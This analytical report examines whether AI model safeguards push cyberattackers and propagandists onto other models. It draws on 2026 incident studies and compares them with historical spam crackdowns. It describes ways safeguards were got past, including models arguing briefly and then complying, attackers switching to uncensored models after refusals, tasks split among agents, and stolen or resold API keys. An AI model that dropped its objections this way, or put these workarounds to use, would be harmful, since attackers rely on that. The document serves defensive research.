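
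Guarding only the hardest steps would have had little effect on this campaign, because apparently none of its steps required the strongest models. The attacker repeated fairly easy steps across hundreds of networks, and if one model had refused a step, another could probably have done it. Monitoring had a better chance of working, since the attacker used commercial accounts for weeks and at least once submitted a victim's passwords, but each provider could see only the requests it received. The victims could have stopped the attacker more simply by taking the login pages off the open internet and requiring proof of identity beyond a password, as AWS advised.

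### An attacker who relied on DeepSeek

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker in Zhuhai, China, who clearly preferred one model to others. The attacker used DeepSeek to run an agent that independently looked for targets, read about known flaws and attempted attacks. While following one of the attacker's instructions, the agent accidentally put the attacker's whole working folder on the open internet, including settings, target lists and logs of the agent's work.

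The attacker had set up several other Chinese models, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, but had only twice used the program that ran them. The history for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had ten entries, nearly all of them checks that the connection and settings worked. There were also signs that the attacker had used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in folders for developing exploits. The server held no record of those conversations, because the attacker had limited what Codex stored there. OpenAI may have its own record, since that setting does not affect the company's safety systems.

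Unit 42 gives two explanations for the light use of Western models. In its summary, it says the pattern fits somebody comparing the products on the market. In its conclusion, it says the Western companies' safeguards probably made their models less useful for autonomous attacks, which probably led the attacker to choose the most permissive model. OpenAI gave some support to the second explanation when it told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign.

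This evidence covers only OpenAI. The recovered history doesn't show the attacker asking Claude to help with an attack, so it contains no refusals from Claude. Unit 42 also gives no dates for OpenAI's refusals, so the attacker may have settled on DeepSeek before they happened. The attacker already had another use for DeepSeek, in a news service that picked out newly published software flaws worth exploiting.

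DeepSeek was also easier to use from China. The attacker connected to it directly but reached Claude and Codex through another company's relay, and OpenAI does not allow access from China. Price and language may have mattered too. But convenience does not always determine which model attackers use. The two operations that OpenAI described in June 2026 hid their location to use ChatGPT even though Chinese models were available to them, and OpenAI said it could not determine why.

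Refusals may well have influenced the attacker, but Unit 42's evidence does not establish that they were the reason the attacker chose the substitute model. Unit 42 has detailed logs from that model but none of the refusals. A dated record showing that one model refused a request and the attacker then gave the same request to another would be stronger evidence. In the Takaichi case, investigators have the refusal but don't know which model, if any, the operators used next.

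DeepSeek's results were poor. The agent first tried to exploit a flaw in one product but gave up when its target's settings blocked the attack. It then compared ten product families, chose another product and sampled about 100 of some 25,000 addresses in China. Three of the systems it checked were running vulnerable versions, but the agent got into none of them, because the attack required a form that anyone could use without logging in. The attacker had more success with conventional methods, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that the attacker had not been very successful overall.

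These failures don't clearly show how capable DeepSeek is. Unit 42 argues that the agent came close, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. A stronger model might have found such targets, or the same login pages might have stopped it.

The missing Codex conversations could change how the case is classified. Unit 42 found that the folders in which the attacker gave Codex full access corresponded to the successful attacks, but it could not verify that Codex had contributed. OpenAI's refusals do not rule this out, because Codex could still have answered harmless-looking requests about the same exploits. If Codex, the guarded model, did help with those attacks, this was partly a case of composition. If it didn't, the attacker used DeepSeek as a substitute and got little from it.

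DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the attacker used the company's hosted service, so DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account. The gap in protection arose because one provider had weaker safeguards than another. That is easier to fix than the loss of control that follows from publishing weights.

### What one company can see

OpenAI had noticed attackers mixing models before it published the Takaichi case. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that the people it banned increasingly appeared to be using several models, but it gave no counts. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether they did so.

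A Russian propaganda operation combined models more elaborately. Its operators had ChatGPT write video scripts, divided the scripts into two-sentence pieces, and had ChatGPT turn each piece into instructions for a video generator. OpenAI believes they made the videos with other companies' tools but could not confirm which. This is composition in the sense that the operators used two models for one task. But OpenAI doesn't describe any refusal that led them to use a second model, and people with no bad intentions also write a script with one model and make the video with another.

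A Russian-speaking malware developer came closer to the attacks that researchers have tested. ChatGPT refused the clearly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI believes the developer then assembled them into malware elsewhere. The developer may have done this by hand or with another model. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the developer abilities unavailable from public sources, so the uplift may have been small, but they could still have saved the developer a good deal of time.

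OpenAI repeatedly says in its reports that it could not confirm what happened next, because it has records only of how people use its own models. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how attackers are using a particular model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*.

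A company that sees only part of an attack may think its safeguards work better or worse than they do. If a user goes quiet after a refusal, the company may believe it stopped an attack that continued with another model. This could easily have happened in the Takaichi case if the user had not come back for help with the paperwork. A company may also blame its own model for an attack that relied mostly on other tools.

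Companies can fill some of the gaps in one another's knowledge of an attacker. In 2025 Anthropic published a detailed account of an influence operation, which allowed OpenAI to recognise the people behind it as ones it had disrupted the year before. Unit 42 likewise learned of the refusals and the disabled account only from OpenAI. Companies usually share this kind of information after an attack, so it helps investigators understand what happened more than it helps a company decide whether to answer a request.

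### What case reports can and cannot establish

The Takaichi campaign shows that refusing to plan an operation does not always stop it, at least when the operation has hundreds of staff. The FortiGate campaign shows that attackers do not always send all their requests to the same company.

Case reports are much better evidence that some attackers switch models than of how often they do. Suppose that a guarded model refuses 100 people who want help with a propaganda campaign, and investigators later publish five cases of switching. Perhaps only those five switched and the other 95 gave up, or perhaps 95 switched and investigators found only five of them. The difference matters to the developer because the refusals prevented 95 campaigns in the first scenario and at most five in the second. People who give up rarely leave anything to investigate, so the published cases consist mostly of people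 who persisted.

The published cases also overrepresent careless attackers. The attackers in both hacking cases left their files on the open internet, and the user in the Takaichi case gave confidential reports to a foreign company's chatbot. Someone who ran an unguarded model on a private machine and sent a guarded one only harmless requests would be much harder to catch. This combination worries researchers most. None of the three cases clearly involves it, but investigators would have trouble finding it even if it were common.

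The organisations that publish these reports have a stake in them. A refusal reflects well on OpenAI, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the kind of attack that Unit 42 describes. These interests give little reason to doubt the logs or the hashtags, which are fairly direct evidence of what people did. Explanations of why an attacker chose one model over another, or of what would have happened without AI, call for more caution.

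Records from many attackers, collected whether or not any model had refused them, would give a better idea of how common switching models is. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, made a start by analysing logs of requests recovered from attackers' own computers.

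## Larger samples of which models attackers choose

Several studies from 2026 cover enough attackers to test whether they have abandoned guarded models for unguarded ones. Most found attackers still using guarded models, Claude in particular, but one reported a shift towards unguarded models. Guarded models refuse some requests and leave records with their developers, so attackers should have abandoned them by now if unguarded models did everything they wanted.

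Attackers may keep using guarded models because the substitutes are worse, in which case a refusal would hinder them, or because guarded models rarely refuse them, in which case they have had no reason to try a substitute. Counting the models attackers use can't distinguish between these explanations. Evidence of what attackers do after a refusal, and how much trouble they take to keep using a guarded model, is more useful.

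### Records that attackers left exposed

Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save a log of requests on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, published Biasini's study, which used such logs from attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reported that the attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake and that most of the models they used were closed.

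Safeguards gave little protection, and attackers rarely needed sophisticated methods to bypass them. One model described a mass-mailing scheme as close to phishing, then withdrew its objection after a short argument. Another built a working tool for flooding websites with traffic before it began objecting repeatedly to helping. By then the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Models did sometimes refuse. One would not run an exploit against a live website or make a form for stealing passwords, although it helped the same operator with other attacks.

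The logs also contain a real-world example of decomposition. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective. The operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that any model had objected. Sun and colleagues had a similar result in the laboratory.

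Most of these attackers did not need a substitute, so their continued use of closed models is weak evidence that the substitutes were worse. One attacker, a Spanish speaker, did need one. The attacker had set up an AI agent to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, but the model refused. The attacker tried for a long time to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The agent copied one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

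Investigators did not have such a complete sequence in the Takaichi case or in Unit 42's. In this case, the refusal delayed the attacker somewhat and apparently prevented nothing. But some of the flaws were basic, such as a developers' shortcut that let anyone skip the login. The uncensored model was good enough for that job, but that doesn't show it could have replaced a guarded model on a harder one.

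The finding that most attackers used closed models depends partly on where Talos looked. The logs come largely from cloud tools. Locally run models can leave files too, especially if the attacker uses them through one of the same programs, but an attacker who runs one in a simple chat program on a private machine would probably never appear in the sample. Suppose half of all attackers use cloud tools and half run models locally, and researchers find the logs of one in ten of the first group and one in a hundred of the second. About 91% of the attackers in the sample would then be cloud users. Talos also picked its published cases to illustrate the range of what it found, so nobody can use them to calculate how often attackers switch.

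The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August 2026 and had left their AI infrastructure open on web servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. One group, working in Spanish and English, used two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro to break into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. All four groups got around the models' safeguards. Servers like these can reveal a mixture of models that one program's request log would miss, but four careless groups are a small sample.

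In almost all cases the groups used older models rather than the newest ones. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike pointed out that legitimate users also do this to save money. Cost seems to have mattered a good deal. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reported CrowdStrike's conclusion that the main obstacle to a larger campaign is the budget for tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use. Even the two groups with simple software broke into many organisations.

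AISI had found DeepSeek far cheaper than closed models for long attack runs, so groups that were short of money had a strong reason to use it for everything. They still used Claude a lot, which suggests that Claude did something they needed better than DeepSeek did, unless somebody else was paying.

Meyers also said that guardrails differ between models, even those from the same company, and that the groups exploited these differences. The Chinese-speaking group, which compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia, relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that receives the requests Fable 5's classifiers flag. Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 is therefore the most convenient substitute for Fable 5, the company's best-guarded public model, for work that Opus 4.8 will do.

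### Why Anthropic found so little misuse of its strongest models

Anthropic can look for misuse among all Claude users, including careful ones who leave nothing on an open server, but not among people who use only other models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to dating fraud. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or of the more restricted Mythos models, except for one case of distillation (training one model on another's answers).

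Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. It also has a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It selected those accounts because it had enough detail to classify what their users did. Their activity included every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage, so as a group these attackers did not reserve Claude for a few difficult steps. But everyone in both samples was using Claude, so neither sample can show how many attackers had stopped using it.

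Restricted access is enough to explain the absence of Mythos. Fable 5 was open to the public only from 9 June, and Anthropic suspended it for a time, so it was available for less than 12 weeks of a nine-month period. The investigators may also have finished the report before learning of some attackers who tried it in August.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. Anyone skilled enough to defeat Fable 5's classifiers may also be good at hiding in other ways, and an attacker using a stolen account looks like its owner. However, Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic on its strongest models should give it a better view of Fable 5 than of its older models. A criminal campaign run on Fable 5 would also have been about the most notable case Anthropic could publish, so it is unlikely to have left one out when selecting cases. Publishing one would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic published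 many failures of its other models.

The best evidence that the safeguards themselves matter comes from Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers created hacking exercises and tried to collect Fable 5's solutions. Fable 5's safeguards spoiled the results, and the researchers eventually gave up. They switched to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic says the researchers chose both specifically because they thought the models' safeguards were weaker.

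This is a direct observation of displacement, but it comes from a competitor and concerns a company with a large technical staff, not a criminal gang. It also complicates the idea that Fable 5's safeguards worked, because GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic doesn't establish how much the other company's answers contributed, but Kaunismaa and colleagues had shown that even a guarded model's harmless answers can strengthen an open-weight model. If the answers helped, Fable 5's safeguards protected Fable 5 but didn't keep the ability to build exploits from people who would later download GLM-5.3.

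Attackers may not have needed Fable 5. Anthropic describes the attacks as familiar ones that began with stolen passwords, unpatched devices or phishing, and Meyers said that CrowdStrike's four groups used no new exploits. Some of the work was harder, though. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Such a group would have found Fable 5 useful, but it was already getting results without it.

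Fable 5 could therefore be absent from criminal cases mostly because it has been on the market only a short time and older models are adequate. Z.ai's retreat is good evidence that the safeguards can make a determined user go elsewhere. There is no comparable evidence yet of criminals trying Fable 5 and giving up.

### What criminals write on forums

In June 2026 the security company ReliaQuest (2026) said that criminals' preference had shifted from mainstream chatbots towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. It quoted a forum user who complained that GPT models had been unusable for a long time. This fits the prediction, but it seems to contradict both Talos and CrowdStrike.

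According to the fuller account in ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, forum users liked open-weight models because they were predictable and private, and because no company could cut off a session. These users accepted lower quality in return. But guarded models still attracted people who wanted better output or in-depth research, and prompts for getting around their safeguards continued to circulate.

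The announcement quotes a forum user who wrote that even the smartest model is useless to criminals who cannot bypass its restrictions, and then describes the move to open-weight models. In the original discussion, however, the user was recommending special accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic give to verified security teams, which allow more cybersecurity work on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Several other users, who wanted a strong model with fewer restrictions rather than a weaker one, then asked how to get such an account.

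ReliaQuest also studied real incidents, but these can't settle which models attackers prefer. *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026) explains that investigators usually recognise AI from small traces, such as the style of the code or comments. These traces may show that an attacker used AI, but they are a poor guide to which model. The evidence for a shift in which models attackers choose therefore comes mostly from what people wrote.

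Exposed logs overrepresent attackers for whom a guarded model worked, and forums have roughly the opposite bias. People post when they need help, have a complaint or want to sell something, and an attacker whose guarded model is working has no reason to post. Forum users may also be less capable than the attackers whom investigators study. In early 2026 Check Point Research (2026) found that most forum users still relied on unstructured prompts, whereas the attackers in its cases gave AI agents carefully prepared instructions. Because the logs and forums overrepresent different groups, both sets of findings could be accurate.

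In a larger forum study, *Threat Zone 2026* (2026), the Russian security company BI.ZONE examined more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels. Its *Dark AI* reported that uncensored models accounted for 22% of posts. The company then tested the most popular of these models, and none produced a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts were well organised but had broken or half-working parts, and the worst did not run. BI.ZONE concluded that such models could save an experienced attacker time but could not make up for a lack of skill. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 would probably do better, though they also need much more computing power.

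Open-source models demand considerable expertise and computing resources, which is one reason to doubt that most attackers have switched to them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) quoted a researcher who thought hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT for that reason.

People who run models locally may also be disappearing from the forums. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers the first half of 2026, found that individual attackers increasingly ran automated tools on their own machines and so needed underground networks less to find or build AI services. The most successful users of unguarded models could therefore be missing from cloud logs, developers' records and forums. All these samples may understate how many attackers have switched, and nobody can estimate by how much from the samples alone.

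ReliaQuest argues that guardrails are worthwhile even if they only push attackers onto weaker models, because the attacks then become less effective. This holds when the weaker model fails at something the attacker needs, as BI.ZONE's tests suggest many did, but it did not hold for the attacker who turned to an uncensored model to break into Telegram apps.

### Stolen and resold access

An attacker can also keep the same model but use someone else's account. Programs connect to a hosted model with an API key, a kind of password that also determines who pays. Someone with another customer's key can use the guarded model under that customer's name and at that customer's expense. Unlike switching to an open-weight model, this doesn't reduce the quality of the model's output.

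Anthropic found several groups using stolen keys. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only keys that other people had left exposed, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, took one victim's key and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. The keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. Axios reported that some attackers in Talos' logs also seemed to be using companies' accounts.

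Theft alone doesn't prove that attackers think guarded models are better, because a stolen key would be worth taking even if an open-weight model were just as good. The key costs nothing to use, hides the attacker among the owner's requests and can be sold. Theft also weakens the earlier inference from cost, since a group that uses stolen keys doesn't pay Claude's higher price.

A Russian-speaking group that had previously stolen data from hotel-booking and financial companies gave clearer evidence of what it valued. It tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing keys for several providers' models, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It said its goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. The group already had working keys for existing models, so it must have expected the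 unreleased one to be worth much more effort. It may have planned to sell the access, but buyers would pay extra only if they also expected a better model.

Forum prices support a similar conclusion, with less certainty. ReliaQuest found a seller offering the special accounts for security teams, first at $140 and later at up to $600, supposedly because demand was high. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for one. The seller also offered API keys at 80% below the official price. ReliaQuest could not fully verify any of this, and the forum users may have lied. But people satisfied with a free open-weight model would have little reason to ask about such accounts.

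Much of what sellers advertise as criminal AI is also access to ordinary models. For *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, researchers at the security company ThreatDown examined the code and network records of storefronts such as WormGPT and Xanthorox in June 2026. Most products were a mainstream model with a prompt to get around its safeguards, a legitimate service resold at a higher price, or a fraud whose sellers took the money and disappeared. The unwitting suppliers included Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Custom models that criminals had trained from scratch were extremely rare. Google had also found that Xanthorox relied on commercial models, although its sellers described it as an independent one.

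BI.ZONE's figures look different from ThreatDown's. It classed about 70% of the uncensored products in its study as open-source models that somebody had trained further to produce malicious content, and only 30% as public models with added prompts. The difference is partly one of definition, because adapting an open-weight model is much easier than training one from scratch. The samples also differed, since ThreatDown traced where a few well-known storefronts sent their requests, while BI.ZONE studied a wide range of posts, including offers of free models that need no storefront. Rapid7 (2026) found both adapted open-weight models and disguised commercial services in the same market.

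ThreatDown argues that criminals' dependence on large AI companies is shrinking. It bases this mainly on downloads of unguarded models, which are weak evidence of crime. It also points out that a criminal would easily choose a free private model over a $50 weekly subscription. If so, the remaining subscribers may lack the skill to run a model or may not know what they are buying. The market for resold access is evidence that some criminals still want guarded models, but its customers may not be the most dangerous criminals.

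Resale also makes it harder to tell which model an attacker used. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot did the reverse, secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek selected users who reached its models through programming agents such as Claude Code, a kind of setup that attackers often use.

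An investigator who finds "DeepSeek" in an attacker's settings may therefore be looking at work that Claude did. Some requests in CrowdStrike's sample could be misattributed this way, though not those from anyone who ran DeepSeek's published weights on their own machine. Misattribution could also make an unguarded or lightly guarded service look like a better substitute than it is, because the guarded model supplied some of the answers.

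A stolen account gets an attacker past some safeguards but not others. An ordinary customer's key lets the attacker avoid bans, regional restrictions and payment, but refusal training and filters still apply. With an account meant for security teams, the filters are looser too. A stolen key also undermines monitoring, because the attacker is using an honest user's established account.

Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a developer can still cancel a stolen key, and its customers can stop leaving keys in public code. Anthropic now requires some users to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. It also tries to trace resold accounts to the organisation behind them, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for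 distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

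## What happened when spammers were pushed off defended networks

No sample of AI misuse covers every model, so these samples can't show how much abuse moves elsewhere when one company tightens its safeguards. Email spam left better records because it reaches its victims whichever suppliers the spammer used. Researchers can set up unused email accounts, count the spam that arrives and see whether the total falls after one supplier changes its rules.

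A spammer selling fake Viagra needed several suppliers. A botnet, a network of infected computers, sent the emails. Each email linked to a website, which needed a domain name and a server, and a bank had to accept the customer's card payment. Between 2008 and 2012, defenders tried cutting off each of these, with very different results.

### From Chinese to Russian addresses

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) controls domain names ending in .cn. For much of 2007 and 2008 it sold them for one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and required little paperwork. This suited spammers, who needed a constant supply of new names because defenders quickly blacklisted old ones.

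On 11 December 2009 CNNIC announced that buyers would have to supply paper documents, and the rule took effect three days later. Buyers needed a written form, a business licence and an identity card, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2010). The lowest reported price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) measured how spammers responded. From mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010, they collected the domain names advertised in three streams of spam. Two of the streams captured all email sent to domains that nobody used, and the third came from individual accounts set up as bait. The researchers also tracked a widely used blacklist. They looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000 names to find out when spammers had bought them.

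New spam registrations in .cn almost disappeared within days. Spammers had rarely bought names in .ru, Russia's domain, but they bought a burst of them immediately after abandoning .cn. By mid-January they were registering about as many names in .ru as they had in .cn. Registrations in .com, .net and .org stayed steady, so the drop in .cn was not part of a general fall in spammers' activity.

Spammers kept linking to .cn sites in their emails for six weeks, then replaced them with .ru sites in a single week in late January. Liu and colleagues inferred that spammers had first used up a stockpile of cheap .cn names, which still worked under the new rule.

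Much of the fall in .cn registrations came before CNNIC's announcement, and the researchers suspected that some buyers had inside knowledge. Registrations had risen in late November, so spammers may have been stocking up. This makes it harder to tell how quickly the rule itself worked, but it doesn't affect the evidence that spammers moved to .ru.

Liu and colleagues concluded that total spam volume had not changed and spammers' costs had risen slightly. Their graphs count domain names, not emails, so an independent count of emails is a useful check. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported that spam was 12% lower in the first quarter of 2010 than in the previous one, but held fairly steady within the quarter, when spammers switched to .ru. Google thought that recent action against botnets might explain some of the drop. Any effect of CNNIC's rule on total spam was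 therefore probably small.

For CNNIC, the policy had worked almost perfectly. In March 2010, a researcher at the Internet Systems Consortium checked one day's spam for Krebs on Security and found about 1,870 newly registered domains belonging to illegal pharmacies. Only 18 ended in .cn, while 1,366 ended in .ru.

Russia was about to introduce a similar rule. From 1 April, buyers of .ru names had to provide a copy of a passport or company registration papers, and the experts Krebs on Security interviewed expected spammers to move on again. Many apparently did not. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) found in *Click Trajectories* that a single Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names) had registered almost 40% of the domains advertised in spam between August and October 2010. One pharmacy they traced was using a .ru name registered on 18 October, more than six months after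 the rule took effect. Similar rules can differ greatly in how much they hinder abusers, perhaps in this case because passport copies were easy to fake or registrars didn't check them carefully.

The American registrar eNom tried a more selective approach. In September 2010 it agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that identifies illegal online pharmacies, and began suspending those pharmacies' domain names. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com pharmacy domains advertised in spam that September and October. eNom had registered 1,223 of them and suspended 825. The owners moved another 151 to other registrars. Of those, 100 belonged to one pharmacy business and were moved within three days.

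Unlike CNNIC's rule, these suspensions disabled names that spammers already owned. But most of the suspensions came on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers had finished collecting the names. An earlier study of one botnet had found that spammers used a name for less than six days on average, so many of the suspended names were probably useless to spammers by then. Even immediate suspensions would have affected only the 9% of names that eNom had registered.

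### Disconnecting a host

Customers of McColo, a hosting company in California, used its servers to control several large botnets. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), those botnets sent more than 75% of the world's spam. On 11 November 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after the Washington Post showed them what its customers were doing.

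Spam fell immediately. Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009) put the drop at 70%, and Spamhaus, which publishes lists of known spam sources, put it at about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low estimates probably came from organisations that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it.

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found evidence consistent with this at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The spam that the provider's blocklists caught fell by a larger proportion than spam overall, so people who already had good blocklists probably noticed less improvement than the headline figures suggest.

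The computers stayed infected after McColo was disconnected. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another company, Spamhaus saw them start sending spam again. Even without McColo, spam began to rise after two weeks. By late January, according to Google, it was up 156%. If Google measured from the low point, that would be about 77% of the old volume. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that spam was back to its old level by the second half of March.

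If the volume changed steadily between those dates, the disconnection prevented roughly six weeks' worth of spam at the previous worldwide rate. That is a large, though temporary, benefit from two companies dropping one customer.

Spammers also seemed to learn from the experience. Google suggested that they were building sturdier botnets, or not running them at full capacity for fear of drawing attention to a new host. When defenders shut down a host called 3FN in 2009, spam volume recovered in less than a month. After they shut down another, Real Host, it recovered in two days. Google described this as diminishing returns, although the later hosts may have been less important than McColo.

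Defenders then targeted the botnets themselves. In late 2009 they crippled one that had infected more than 250,000 computers, and in early 2010 they disrupted several others, but spam held steady that quarter. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet could buy or rent another. Google was selling spam filters at the time, so it had some interest in concluding that customers would still need them. But its figures are consistent with the other evidence that hosts and botnets were easy to replace.

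### Why banks were harder to replace

By 2010 most spammers were advertisers working on commission. The businesses they advertised, called affiliate programmes, ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. Levchenko and colleagues traced this whole chain for medicines, copies of luxury products and pirated software. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, identified the programmes behind the sites and placed more than 100 orders. For 76 purchases, their card issuer told them which bank had received the money.

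Those 76 payments went to only 13 banks. When payments are weighted by spam volume, three banks handled over 95% of the goods, and one in Azerbaijan handled over 60%. The weighting assumes that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which was true of nearly every purchase the researchers made.

Levchenko and colleagues considered how many alternatives a spammer had and what it cost to switch, because concentration alone did not make the banks a good target. Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single registrar having sold almost 40% of the domains, but spammers could easily have gone elsewhere.

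| Supplier | Alternatives in 2010 | Cost or delay of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | About 900 for common endings such as .com | Under $1 a name in bulk |
| Web host | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | From about $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
| Bank | Few willing to take such customers | Five days at the very least, and often weeks |

Banks were scarce because they had more to lose than registrars did. A bank that accepts card payments for a shop has to refund cheated customers if the shop disappears, and the card networks can fine it for accepting illegal business. Many banks refused risky sellers. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that those willing to accept them commonly held back 10% of the seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller whose account closed after a complaint could lose all that money.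 Sellers also needed the card networks, because only Visa and Mastercard reached enough Western customers.

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months. Many programmes changed banks, but mostly to others already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. This supported the claim that alternatives were scarce, but didn't show what would happen if somebody started closing accounts.

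### What happened when accounts closed

McCoy and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, could test this because companies whose products the sellers were copying had begun complaining to the card networks. A company would place a test order and send the evidence to the network, which identified the bank that received the payment and asked it to act. The seller's account usually disappeared within 30 days.

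Over two years the researchers tried to place 676 orders with 40 programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, and succeeded 429 times. Whenever a programme stopped using an account, they checked how the programme's next successful order went through, if there was one. The table compares accounts that had received a complaint with those that had not.

| | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
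|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |
| Next payment at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Next payment at a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove sellers to other banks but did not usually put them out of business straight away. Online pharmacies were slightly more likely to keep taking payments after a complaint than without one, though with only 32 accounts the difference may be due to chance. The software figure is better for the defenders, but it represents only six of 16 accounts. Some orders may also have failed because the seller recognised the researchers and turned them away.

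The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence that the software campaign worked. In late November 2011 one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the software programmes had closed.

McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of one large software manufacturer, which had complained about every programme and then pursued each new account. Any bank that accepted these sellers could therefore expect trouble. Two programmes kept their banks because they stopped selling that manufacturer's products. They continued to sell pirated software from other companies, none of which had complained.

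Action against the pharmacies was less thorough, and most of them adapted, though this was more expensive than the spammers' move from .cn to .ru. Some began to demand photo identification from new customers to keep out investigators, which also drove away real buyers. One advertiser estimated that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Other pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments had carried the correct label, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, which exposed the sellers and their banks to heavier penalties.

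Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that interfering with payments could also limit the activity of services that flood websites with traffic for a fee.

However, a bottleneck lasts only while the alternatives are poor. Some sellers who lost their card accounts tried Bitcoin, apparently without success, because customers in 2012 were not used to it. By 2025 cryptocurrency accounted for about 20% of the money that people in Singapore lost to scams, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Persuading a victim to transfer savings differs from selling pills, but criminals evidently now have a usable way around the banks that they lacked in 2012.

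### Moving to a different audience

In all these cases, spammers changed suppliers and kept emailing the same people. Abusers can also change how they reach people, for instance by switching from email to text messages or social media, where they may reach a different audience and face different defences.

Since 31 January 2023, Singapore has labelled text messages from unregistered sender names as likely scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams And Usage Of Online Messaging Channels* (2024) reported that messages impersonating the transport authority then fell significantly. But criminals turned to Apple's iMessage and to RCS, a newer messaging system on Android phones, because the register covers neither. By November 2025 the police had seen over 120 cases of scammers using iMessage or Google Messages to impersonate Singapore's postal service, according to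 the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025).

The scammers probably lost few potential victims by moving. Fake iMessages appear in the same list as genuine text messages, and people can't easily tell them apart. The police ordered Apple and Google to block or filter senders who used the names of government agencies, and to make unknown senders' chosen names less prominent. The first measure did not protect the names of private companies. In August 2026 the Singapore Police Force was still warning the public about fake couriers (*Police Advisory on Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies via Apple iMessage*, 2026).

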